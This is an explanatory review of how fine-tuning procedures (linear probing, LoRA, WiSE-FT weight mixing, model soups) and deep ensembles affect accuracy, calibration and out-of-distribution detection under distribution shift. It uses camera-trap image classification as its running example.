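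Suppose a pretrained network reduces a photograph to one number by adding the spots visible in daylight to the spots visible in infrared, each with a weight of 1. The final layer multiplies this number by another weight. An ocelot should score 1 in either kind of light, so the right final weight is 1. All the training photographs show ocelots in daylight. Linear probing changes only the final weight, which reaches 1, so infrared ocelots also score correctly. Fine-tuning from a final weight of 0 changes both the final weight and the daylight weight, and stops when their product is 1. With very small steps, the final weight ends at 0.79 and the daylight weight at 1.27. The infrared weight is still 1, so an infrared ocelot scores only 0.79. If the final weight had started at 2, the infrared ocelot would have scored 1.82.

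In this linear setting, when the pretrained features are close to ideal, fine-tuning does worse than linear probing on inputs outside the training data at every point in training, so early stopping doesn't solve the problem. The team's experiments with deep networks were consistent with this. Even when the team used the shifted test images to choose the learning rate and stopping point, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy on those images, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

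The evidence for the mechanism is less clear-cut in deep networks. On a task with 17 groups of animals, fine-tuning moved the embeddings of shifted images nearly as much as those of familiar images (an average of 0.0167 versus 0.0188). More persuasively, training the final layer before fine-tuning cut both movements to about 0.001 and raised accuracy on shifted images from 77.8% to 82.6%.

### Effective robustness rises and then disappears

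*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to track effective robustness through fine-tuning. The researchers tested networks after every epoch, including some pretrained on Google's collection of 300 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The pretrained networks' effective robustness peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined. By convergence it had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Networks trained from random initial weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

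Accuracy on shifted images can still rise during this decline in effective robustness. The team's fitted line predicts an ImageNetV2 accuracy of about 57% for a model with 70% on ImageNet, and about 69% for a model with 80%. A model that goes from 70% on ImageNet and 61% on ImageNetV2 to 80% and 69% loses all 4 points of effective robustness but gains 8 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. Stopping at the peak of effective robustness would therefore be a poor choice for most developers.

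Longer fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy on shifted data. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and iWildCam gradually became worse at generalizing to shifted data as training continued.

Andreassen and colleagues tried several remedies, but none kept effective robustness high at high accuracy. One was to mix pretraining images back into fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 alone, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing in the pretraining images kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but did not improve effective robustness.

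At its peak, the best of these networks correctly labelled 10% of the images that every ordinary ImageNet model in the comparison got wrong. A partly fine-tuned network therefore makes different mistakes from a fully fine-tuned one, which suggests combining the two might help.

### When richer pretraining ended with lower robustness

In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tested how much robustness networks keep after fine-tuning on small datasets. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, corrupted images and objects in unusual positions. They fine-tuned a network on one variant, measured the change in its accuracy on the other seven, and repeated this for each variant. The network's score is the average change.

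The table compares four networks with the same ViT architecture, all of which had further training on ImageNet-1k before the test. Adding each score to the network's initial average gives its accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning:

| First pretraining set | Average accuracy before (%) | Change (points) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 42.7 | +1.3 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-21k | 57.8 | −5.5 | 52.3 |
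| OpenAI's 400 million captioned images | 60.6 | −38.0 | 22.6 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion captioned images | 61.5 | −38.1 | 23.4 |

The two networks with the highest initial accuracy had the lowest final accuracy. Results were similar for CLIP models without extra ImageNet training that differed mainly in the amount of LAION training data. Average accuracy fell from 38.6% to 31.3% with 100 million images, from 42.6% to 18.8% with 400 million, and from 48.7% to 15.7% with 2 billion.

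These losses depended more on the size of the fine-tuning set than on the style of its images. CLIP models lost much more accuracy when they trained on only a few images per class. Unusual image styles don't explain the losses, because the LAION-2B network's accuracy on ImageNet-R still fell from 68.8% to 36.3% when the team fine-tuned it on ordinary photographs from ImageNet's validation set. A random final layer can't explain them either, because every network started with a working classifier.

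The optimizer and learning rate also mattered a great deal. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. With AdamW and a rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B network learned the new data just as well but lost only 4.8 points instead of 38.1. It ended at about 57%, more than 10 points above the ImageNet-1k network. Models with the richest pretraining still lost the most under these settings, so the study is good evidence that they need careful fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that a developer should start from a smaller checkpoint.

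### Train the final layer first

Linear probing is the cheapest way to protect the pretrained features. The developer can compute each training image's embedding once, store it and train only the final layer. Kumar and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning and with a two-stage procedure, probing followed by full fine-tuning, on ten distribution shifts:

| Procedure | Average ID accuracy (%) | Average shifted accuracy (%) |
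|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing did better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were ImageNetV2 and a similar re-creation of CIFAR-10, whose images closely resemble the training data. Fine-tuning also did better on the animal task when the team used a weaker checkpoint (71% on shifted images, compared with 66% for probing), since there is less reason to preserve poor pretrained features.

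Probing first adds little computation, because full fine-tuning accounts for most of the total. On ImageNet, the team halved the number of epochs in each stage so that the total computation matched that of ordinary fine-tuning. The two-stage procedure had the highest or joint-highest average accuracy on five of the six training tasks, but it did worse on satellite images. Compared with fine-tuning, it raised accuracy from 32.0% to 36.8% in Africa and Europe but lowered it from 56.5% to 51.8% in North America, where the training images came from. It would fail the test for a joint improvement on that task because ID accuracy fell.

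### Restrict the size of the update

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The developer keeps the pretrained weight matrix $W_0$, which has $q$ rows and $s$ columns, fixed and trains two smaller matrices. $B$ has $q$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $s$ columns, where $r$ is small. For a 768 by 768 matrix with $r = 8$, the developer trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, which saves memory. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the exact pretrained network. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ to get a network of the original size that takes no more compute to run.

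Training only a small number of weights can still change a model's behaviour a lot. On ImageNet-RIB, LoRA limited the loss to 3.6 points for the LAION-2B network with extra ImageNet training. But when Hwang and colleagues applied LoRA to the LAION-2B CLIP model without that extra training, the loss was 52.5 points, compared with 37.4 for full fine-tuning.

### Mix the original and fine-tuned weights

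Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a way to recover robustness after fine-tuning. Their method, WiSE-FT, takes a weighted average of every weight in the original network, $\theta_0$, and the corresponding weight in the fine-tuned network, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

If a weight is 0.20 in the original network and 0.30 after fine-tuning, it becomes 0.25 at $\alpha = 0.5$. The result is a single network, so it takes the same compute to run as the original or the fine-tuned one, and trying another value of $\alpha$ requires no training. The original network must already be able to do the task to some extent, as CLIP can.

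The team fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five natural shifts:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, $\alpha = 0$ | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned, $\alpha = 1$ | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Equal mixture, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Best $\alpha$ for each column | 87.1 | 77.4 |

Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.8 points on the shifted images. The best mixtures improved on the fine-tuned model, raising accuracy from 86.2% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 68.6% to 77.4% on the shifted images. However, the team used the test results to choose $\alpha$ separately for each column, so the figures in the last row may come from different models. The equal mixture is the fairer comparison, and it still made over a quarter fewer errors than the fine-tuned model on the shifted images.

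The mixture is much more accurate than choosing one of the two models at random for each image, which would give 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted images. One reason is that the models make different mistakes. The original model tends to have the larger margin between its top two logits on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so the more reliable model often has more influence on the mixture. This explanation is exact only when fine-tuning changes just the final layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the logits. For whole networks, accuracy in experiments stayed high all along the line between the two sets of weights, but why this happens is an open question.

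WiSE-FT also worked on harder tasks. On iWildCam, the equal mixture improved performance at new camera locations by 6.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning, although the original CLIP model scored below 30% on the task. In-distribution performance never fell by more than 0.3 points across iWildCam and five further shifts.

The method also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Models trained with two learning rates could differ by only 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by as much as 8 points on shifted images, so a developer who checks only familiar images can easily pick the worse rate. Mixing in the original weights removed most of the loss in accuracy from a bad choice. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied the same formula to language models fine-tuned on mathematics, to keep both the accuracy of late checkpoints and the more varied answers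 of early ones.

### Average several fine-tuned models

Developers often fine-tune a checkpoint many times with different settings and keep only the best model. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) instead averages the weights of several of these models. A uniform soup includes them all. A greedy soup starts with the model with the highest validation accuracy, then adds the others one at a time, keeping each only if the soup's validation accuracy does not fall.

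The greedy recipe selected five of 72 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Averaging their weights gave a model with an accuracy of 81.0% on ImageNet and 50.8% on shifted images, compared with 80.4% and 47.8% for the best single model. The uniform soup was slightly more accurate on shifted images, at 51.5%, but less accurate on ImageNet, at 80.0%. Running a soup takes the same compute as running one model, whereas averaging the models' predictions would require running each of them. Training so many models takes a lot of compute, but this isn't an added burden if the developer was going to test many settings anyway.

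Weight averaging normally works only when the models start from the same checkpoint. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that averaging separately pretrained language models gave nearly random performance, while averaging models that continued training from a pretrained model slightly outperformed ensembling. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) found mixed results even when the averaged models shared a checkpoint and differed in a single training setting.

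Recent work tries to reduce the amount of training needed. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) reweights the components of one fine-tuned model, layer by layer, and keeps much of the benefit of a soup. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) combines two fine-tuned models with the original, but needs a small validation set from the setting where the model will be used, so a camera-trap team would have to label some photographs from the new site.

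### The procedures on one benchmark

Hwang and colleagues tested all of these procedures on ImageNet-RIB. Their soup averaged the original network, an ordinary fine-tuned one and two fine-tuned with penalties for forgetting. The table shows the average change in accuracy on the other variants, in points:

| Procedure | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
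| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| WiSE-FT, equal mixture | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 |
| Soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 |

Weight averaging did best for the networks pretrained on ImageNet. For those pretrained on LAION-2B, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights equally was not enough to undo the damage from fine-tuning. A mixture with 90% of the original weights lost only 2.4 points, but the team found that ratio by looking at the test results, and it keeps little of what the network learned in fine-tuning.

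Linear probing before fine-tuning hardly helped the LAION-2B network, probably because it already had a trained final layer. In the last column, linear probing and LoRA seem to preserve robustness best, but the network also learns much less with them. When the ImageNet-1k network was fine-tuned on ImageNet-R, its accuracy on the training images rose from 38.0% to 98.4% with full fine-tuning, but only to 60.4% with linear probing and 41.8% with LoRA. A procedure that barely changes a network will preserve its robustness, so the robustness score is only meaningful alongside accuracy on the new task.

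### Calibration and OOD detection after fine-tuning

Procedures that preserve accuracy under distribution shift don't necessarily improve calibration. *Model soups* compares a soup of 20 models that differed only in their random seeds with an ensemble of the same models, and the ensemble improved calibration more than the soup did. *LT-Soups* (2025) reports better calibration from a soup than from full or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, on a version of Tiny ImageNet in which some classes are rare. Its soup combines models trained on subsets with different class balances, so the improvement may come from the rebalancing as well as the averaging.

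Linear probing before fine-tuning can make calibration worse. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found that the final layer's weights grow a lot during probing, because increasing them is an easy way to reduce the training loss when the features are frozen. Large final weights help preserve the features, since a small change in an embedding then has a large effect on the logits, but they also raise confidence. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the model's confidence is 0.88. Doubling the final layer's weights doubles the logits and raises confidence to 0.98 without changing the predicted label. Temperature scaling can correct this, so developers who probe first should recalibrate after fine-tuning.

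More recent studies measure calibration directly, mostly for prompt tuning, which freezes CLIP's weights and learns a few input vectors that help describe the classes. On four natural shifts of ImageNet, *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average ECE of 3.92% for the original CLIP model, 3.00% for a tuned baseline and 2.03% for the new method. On classes left out of tuning, the new method reduced ECE from the baseline's 2.90% to 1.95%. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) evaluates accuracy and ECE on the same four shifts. Adapting a model can therefore improve its calibration under shift, at least when the changes are small and the method is designed for it.

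*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) suggests that the effect varies because fine-tuning changes both the logits and the accuracy, and calibration gets worse when the two changes don't match. The paper uses this idea to correct the confidence of individual predictions, and reports better calibration than earlier corrections across five fine-tuning methods and 11 datasets.

Evidence on OOD detection is harder to find. *M-PFT* tests the model on classes left out of tuning, but the model receives their names at test time and has to label them rather than reject them. Hwang and colleagues excluded ImageNet-O from their benchmark because it tests OOD detection, and the main experiments on WiSE-FT and on probing before fine-tuning measured accuracy. Preserving pretrained features might help a camera-trap classifier detect a porcupine that isn't on its label list, since fine-tuning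 on ocelots and antelopes does nothing to preserve the features that distinguish porcupines. But mixing weights changes the size of the logits, which could make some detection scores worse. A team using WiSE-FT can check this without further training by measuring AUROC on species left out of fine-tuning, along with accuracy and ECE on unseen cameras, at several values of $\alpha$.

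## Ensembling several models

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models usually raises accuracy on familiar and shifted data. It improves calibration when the models are overconfident, as they often are under distribution shift, but can worsen it when they are not. Gains in OOD detection are smaller, and all the gains shrink when the models make the same mistakes. Unlike a model soup, which averages weights, an ensemble can combine models with different architectures, but every prediction requires running all of them.

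### Why averaging reduces error

To make a deep ensemble, a developer trains the same network several times on the full training set, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training images, so each run ends with different weights. For a new image, every network computes a probability for each label, and the ensemble averages each label's probability across the networks. The label with the highest average is the prediction, and that average is the confidence.

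For squared error, one can calculate exactly how much averaging helps. Let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the probabilities that $M$ networks give to one label, let $\bar{p}$ be their average, and let $y$ be 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not. Each network's error splits into two parts:

$$p_m - y = (p_m - \bar{p}) + (\bar{p} - y)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the networks gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term is zero because deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

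$$(\bar{p} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - \bar{p})^2$$

An ensemble that averages its members' predictions has a squared error equal to the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose a photograph shows an ocelot and three networks give "ocelot" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.22. The average prediction is 0.6, and the variance is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.06. The ensemble's squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, which equals 0.22 − 0.06.

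Because the spread is never negative, the ensemble's squared error is never higher than the average squared error of its members. The same is true of the Brier score, which adds up squared errors over the labels. This holds for photographs from both new and familiar cameras. But the ensemble can do worse than its best member, as in the example, where the first network alone had an error of 0.01.

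Accuracy has no such guarantee. If two networks give the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.51 and a third gives it 0, two of the three are right, but the average is 0.34, so the ensemble is wrong. Accuracy usually rises in practice because networks tend to be less confident where they make different mistakes.

### Results under increasing corruption

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles* (2017). They wanted a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over the weights instead of one value for each. In some experiments, they trained networks on one kind of image, such as handwritten digits, and tested them on another, such as letters. Adding networks to the ensemble made its combined predictions on the unfamiliar images less certain.

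*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) then tested how well such methods work as familiar images become harder to recognize. The researchers trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer networks on ImageNet, and corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks, temperature scaling, several Bayesian methods, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly while randomly switching off some of its units.

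Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as corruption increased. Ensembles had the highest accuracy on corrupted images. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was similar to the other methods' under mild corruption and lower under severe corruption. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images, but its ECE rose considerably with corruption because the temperature was fitted on clean validation images.

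The results on handwritten digits were less favourable to ensembles. When the team rotated or shifted the digits far enough, stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method, gave better probabilities than any other method, although it was the least accurate on ordinary digits. Most of the methods also labelled letters as digits with high confidence. An ensemble can therefore lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs and still leave it much too high.

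### When averaging makes confidence too low

Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, showed that ensembling does not always improve calibration. Averaging cannot raise the mean confidence. Whatever label the ensemble chooses, each member's probability for that label is at most the member's own highest probability, so

$$\max_k \bar{p}_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_{m,k}$$

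If accuracy rises while confidence stays the same or falls, overconfident members give a better calibrated ensemble, but well-calibrated members give an underconfident one. Two invented cases illustrate this:

| | Members' accuracy (%) | Members' confidence (%) | Ensemble's accuracy (%) | Ensemble's confidence (%) | Change in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident members | 80 | 90 | 84 | 87 | Gap falls from 10 points to 3 |
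| Calibrated members | 80 | 80 | 84 | 77 | Gap rises from 0 points to 7 |

This probably explains much of the pattern that Ovadia and colleagues found. Severe corruption makes the members overconfident, and averaging corrects part of that overconfidence, but there is less to correct on familiar images. The newer checkpoints that are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs would be poor candidates for ensembling without recalibration.

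*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) reports a large loss of calibration from ensembling. They briefly fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on photographs of 37 breeds of pet. Ensembling four such models raised accuracy from 81.4% to 89.2% but also raised ECE from 8.6% to 13.3%. They don't report whether confidence was too high or too low, but average confidence cannot exceed an accuracy of 89.2% by more than 10.8 points, so at least part of the calibration error must be underconfidence. The Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.17, so the ensemble's probabilities were still better overall.

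Rahaman and Thiery correct the underconfidence by applying temperature scaling to the averaged predictions. Scaling each member before averaging doesn't fix it, because averaging calibrated members causes the underconfidence. Their correction largely answers the objection on familiar data. As with any temperature fitted on familiar data, developers still have to check the result under distribution shift.

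### Would one larger model do as well?

Five networks take five times as much computation as one, so it may be fairer to compare an ensemble with a single larger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared ensembles with single models of similar accuracy and found that larger single models could match the ensembles' gains in uncertainty estimation and robustness. The ensembles' accuracy on shifted data was about what their in-distribution accuracy would predict, so ensembling added no effective robustness.

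Ovadia and colleagues had reached a different result when they doubled the number of filters in their networks. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals under medium and severe corruption. But doubling the filters in every layer only roughly quadruples the number of weights, while their ensembles had ten times as many weights as a single network. Widening is also only one way to enlarge a network, and a better architecture or a larger checkpoint might have helped.

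The two findings are compatible if an ensemble's benefits come mainly from its higher accuracy. A larger model can then replace the ensemble if it is equally accurate, as the models chosen by Abe and colleagues were. An ensemble is most useful to a team that already runs the largest suitable checkpoint, or whose dataset is too small for a larger network to help. Ensembling also needs no new code, and the team can train the models one after another on the same machine.

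### Disagreement as a sign of an unfamiliar input

Disagreement among an ensemble's members also provides information that a single network lacks. All members learn from the same labelled photographs, so they should mostly agree on similar inputs. If the dataset contains no porcupines, nothing in training forces the members to agree about one, so disagreement may indicate an unfamiliar input.

A common measure of disagreement is mutual information. The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ is high when a prediction spreads its probability over several labels. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

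$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Suppose two networks choose between "ocelot" and "antelope". For a badly blurred photograph, both give each label a probability of 0.5. For a photograph of a porcupine, one gives "ocelot" 0.99 and the other gives "antelope" 0.99. Their average probability for each label is 0.5 for both photographs, so the maximum softmax probability is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 for both. Mutual information is 0 for the blurred photograph and 0.64 for the porcupine.

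Averaging the outputs and then applying a standard score discards this difference. Averaging also lowers confidence on both difficult familiar photographs and unfamiliar ones, and AUROC improves only if the order of their scores changes. These are plausible reasons why OOD detection on camera traps barely changed when Corso and colleagues ensembled their models.

Turkoglu and colleagues tested both kinds of score on ensembles of four transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. With the maximum softmax probability, ensembling raised AUROC from 76.6% to 79.2%. In a separate run, the ensemble's AUROC was 81.9% with entropy and 82.5% with mutual information. Disagreement was on average about three times as high on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones, but the two ranges overlapped too much for a large gain. In the same run, a kind of ensemble that needs fewer computing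 resources had a lower AUROC with mutual information (82.7%) than with entropy (83.9%).

The paper describes mutual information as the more informative score for OOD detection. In these results it was better only for the full ensemble, and one run is not enough to establish that difference. Abe and colleagues also found that diversity among members contributed little to OOD detection. Members can also agree on a wrong answer. If every network has learned to associate spines and short legs with peccaries, all of them may confidently label the porcupine a peccary.

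The choice of checkpoint may matter more. On the same pair of datasets, a single vision transformer that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned from an ImageNet-21k checkpoint did much better than any of these ensembles. A camera-trap team trying to improve OOD detection would therefore do well to compare checkpoints and detection scores before training more ensemble members.

### When members make the same mistakes

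Averaging models' predictions reduces squared error only by the amount of spread among them, so an ensemble of identical models gains nothing. This is a particular concern with pretrained models, because when several runs start from one checkpoint, the seed changes only the initial weights of the new final layer, the order of the data and any random augmentation. The runs often end with weights close enough to average into one network (a model soup), which suggests that their predictions will be similar too.

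Ensembling models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint still has some benefit. On four image tasks, Turkoglu and colleagues found that ensembles of four such models were 3 to 8 percentage points more accurate than a single model. Part of that gain may reflect weak fine-tuning, because a single model they fine-tuned differently matched or beat the ensemble on two of the tasks. The gains were smaller for language models. Ensembling eight BERT models raised accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2% on judging whether film reviews were positive, and ensembling three LLaMA-2 models raised accuracy from 84.7% to 85.8% on school science questions.

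Using different checkpoints may not produce different mistakes either. In *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models*, Tanna, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of combining six pretrained models that classify rows of a table, such as loan applications. These models take labelled rows as input and classify new rows without further training. The tests covered 153 tasks.

To measure how similar the models' mistakes were, the team used the Q-statistic. For two models, let $a$ be the number of cases that both get right, $d$ the number that both get wrong, and $b$ and $c$ the numbers that only one gets right:

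$$Q = \frac{ad - bc}{ad + bc}$$

$Q$ is 0 if the two models' mistakes are independent, and 1 if at least one model is never right where the other is wrong. Suppose two models each get 885 of 1,000 cases right, and that both are right on 850 cases and both are wrong on 80. Then $Q$ is about 0.96. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only about 13 cases. The average $Q$ for the six tabular models was 0.961.

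With so much overlap, ensembling helped little. Only the most elaborate of the six methods, which fed the first round of predictions into a second round of models, did significantly better than TabICLv2, the strongest single model. It was 0.18 points more accurate but took 253 times as long (178.5 seconds per task compared with 0.7). Averaging did significantly worse than TabICLv2, even with three seeds for each model, partly because it gave weight to less accurate models.

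These results may understate the benefit of ensembling. TabICLv2 already averages its own predictions over reordered columns and labels, so the baseline was in effect a small ensemble. Ensembling can also protect against choosing the wrong model, even when it does not beat the best one. It took results on all 153 tasks to show that TabICLv2 was the strongest model. A user who had picked one of the other five would have had a mean accuracy between 84.8% and 87.8%, compared with 88.1% for a greedy method that repeatedly adds whichever model helps most on validation data.

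*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, 2026) fine-tuned six networks with different architectures and checkpoints to sort brain scans into three types of tumour and "no tumour". On 1,600 test images, their accuracies ranged from 94.5% to 95.6%. Averaging their predictions gave 95.4%, so ensembling did not improve on the best single network. The six networks had 52 misclassified images in common. Some of these errors may come from wrong labels, which no ensemble could fix.

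Calibration did improve, with an ECE of 0.019 for the average compared with 0.031 to 0.043 for the individual networks after temperature scaling. Scaling on easier validation images had left the individual networks overconfident on the test images, and averaging should help in that case.

The networks differed much more on 1,675 scans from another collection. Their accuracies ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%, with a mean of 89.6%, while the simple average of their predictions reached 95.0%. The network with the highest validation accuracy was the one that scored 77.6%. Agreement on familiar data therefore does not reliably predict how much an ensemble will help under distribution shift. The study used one seed for each network and did not measure OOD detection.

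### Combining a standard model with a robust one

A developer can combine models with different strengths instead of relying on random seeds for variety. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) paired a standard model, which did better on familiar data, with a robust one, which did better on shifted data. For some tasks, the robust model was a linear probe and the standard one was a fully fine-tuned network. For ImageNet, the pair was the original CLIP model and a fine-tuned version.

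The method applies temperature scaling to each model on familiar validation data and then averages their probabilities. It needs no shifted data. Averages over 11 natural shifts were:

| Model | ID accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 |

Calibration matters because the two models can be overconfident by different amounts. Suppose that, in a choice between two labels, the standard model gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 and the robust model gives it 0.8. The average is 0.55, so the ensemble is right. If the standard model's logits were three times as large, its probability for the correct label would be about 0.07 and the average would fall to 0.44. The ensemble would then be wrong only because the less reliable model was more confident. On one task, labelling photographs after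 training on sketches, calibration raised the ensemble's accuracy from 78.7% to 86.1%.

This is consistent with Rahaman and Thiery's advice to calibrate after averaging. Models that differ only by seed usually have similar confidence, so calibrating them separately does not make their average more accurate. When the models are very different, calibrating them first gives each an appropriate influence on the average. The developer can then recalibrate the average to correct any remaining underconfidence.

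On iWildCam, the robust model used CORAL, which pushes a network to treat all cameras alike. The ensemble reached 84.0% accuracy on familiar cameras, compared with 82.4% for the standard model and 81.8% for the robust one. On new cameras, even an uncalibrated average of the two models reached 65.3%, compared with 61.1% and 63.0%. Temperature scaling on familiar cameras reduced the standard model's ECE on new cameras from 19.5% to 3.2%. Scaling usually transferred less well. Across all tasks, the average ECE on shifted data after scaling was still 11.3% for the standard models and 6.8% for the robust ones.

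Most of the benefit under distribution shift came from the robust models. Where several models of each kind were available, pairs of robust models averaged 76.2% on shifted data, close to the 76.5% for mixed pairs, while pairs of standard models averaged 68.8%. Mixed pairs did better than robust pairs on familiar data, at 91.8% compared with 89.7%. A developer who cares only about new sites might therefore gain little from adding the standard model.

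Ensembling a standard model with a robust one can help when a shortcut is absent from the new data, but it fails when the shortcut is misleading there. Suppose a standard model has learned to associate streams with ocelots, but at a new site ocelots live on dry ridges and antelopes gather at the streams. The standard model will then favor the wrong label, and combining it with the robust model gives lower accuracy than the robust model alone. On three tasks that reversed a pattern in this way, the ensemble's accuracy lay between those of the two models.

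### Weights fitted on familiar data

Giving better models more weight can do worse than a simple average under distribution shift, because the weights usually come from familiar validation data and can be badly wrong when the data changes. When Kumar and colleagues chose weights to maximize validation accuracy, accuracy on shifted data averaged 72.1% over all 14 tasks, including the three with misleading patterns. The calibrated ensemble with equal weights averaged 74.7%, and the two did about equally well on familiar data.

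In the brain-tumour study, fitting the ensemble weights on validation data gave 71% of the total weight to the network that did worst on the external scans. The weighted ensemble was 95.5% accurate on the original test set but 78.3% accurate on the external scans, where an equally weighted ensemble was 95.0% accurate.

Training another model to combine the predictions can also harm calibration. Tanna and colleagues did this with logistic regression and got competitive accuracy, but the resulting probabilities ranked worst on log-loss among the ensembles. The combining model had learned to make predictions more extreme. Equal weights are a safer default unless some members are clearly much weaker or the developer has labelled data from the setting where the ensemble will be used.

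### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble stores and runs every network separately. Other versions save memory or computation by sharing most of the weights or deriving several predictions from one network. Gillis and Trappenberg rate full ensembles as the best source of uncertainty estimates because networks trained separately can reach quite different solutions, while many resource-saving methods explore variations on one solution. They also say that some of the best methods for OOD detection run a single network once and measure an input's distance from the training data.

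Singular value ensembles, which Turkoglu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, are designed for pretrained models. The method factors each weight matrix as

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

Here $V^\top$ expresses an input in terms of a set of perpendicular directions, $\Sigma$ stretches or shrinks it along each direction, and $U$ maps the result to the output. The members share the same fixed $U$ and $V$, and each learns its own stretching factors, biases and final layer. For a 768 by 768 matrix, each member needs only 768 factors. Each member's factors start about 1% away from the original ones so that the members develop differently.

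Each cell in the next table gives accuracy and then ECE, both in percent, for ensembles of four members. "Factors only" means a single model that learned new stretching factors:

| Task | Single model, usual fine-tuning | Full ensemble | Single model, factors only | Singular value ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 kinds of flower | 86.3 / 3.9 | 91.5 / 0.9 | 91.8 / 1.8 | 95.4 / 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.1 / 6.2 | 85.4 / 3.9 | 82.6 / 1.1 | 85.6 / 2.1 |
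| 47 textures | 60.2 / 11.6 | 65.4 / 7.6 | 78.4 / 8.2 | 79.5 / 6.3 |
| 37 breeds of pet | 81.4 / 8.6 | 89.2 / 13.3 | 87.2 / 1.9 | 90.1 / 2.2 |

The ensemble of factor-only models was at least as accurate as the full ensemble on all four tasks, but much of its advantage came from the fine-tuning method. On textures, learning only the factors raised a single model's accuracy by 18 points, and ensembling added 1 more. On CIFAR-100, ensembling raised accuracy by 3 points and AUROC for OOD detection from 77.6% to 81.6%, but ECE rose from 1.1% to 2.1%. Here again, averaging worsened the calibration of members that were already well calibrated.

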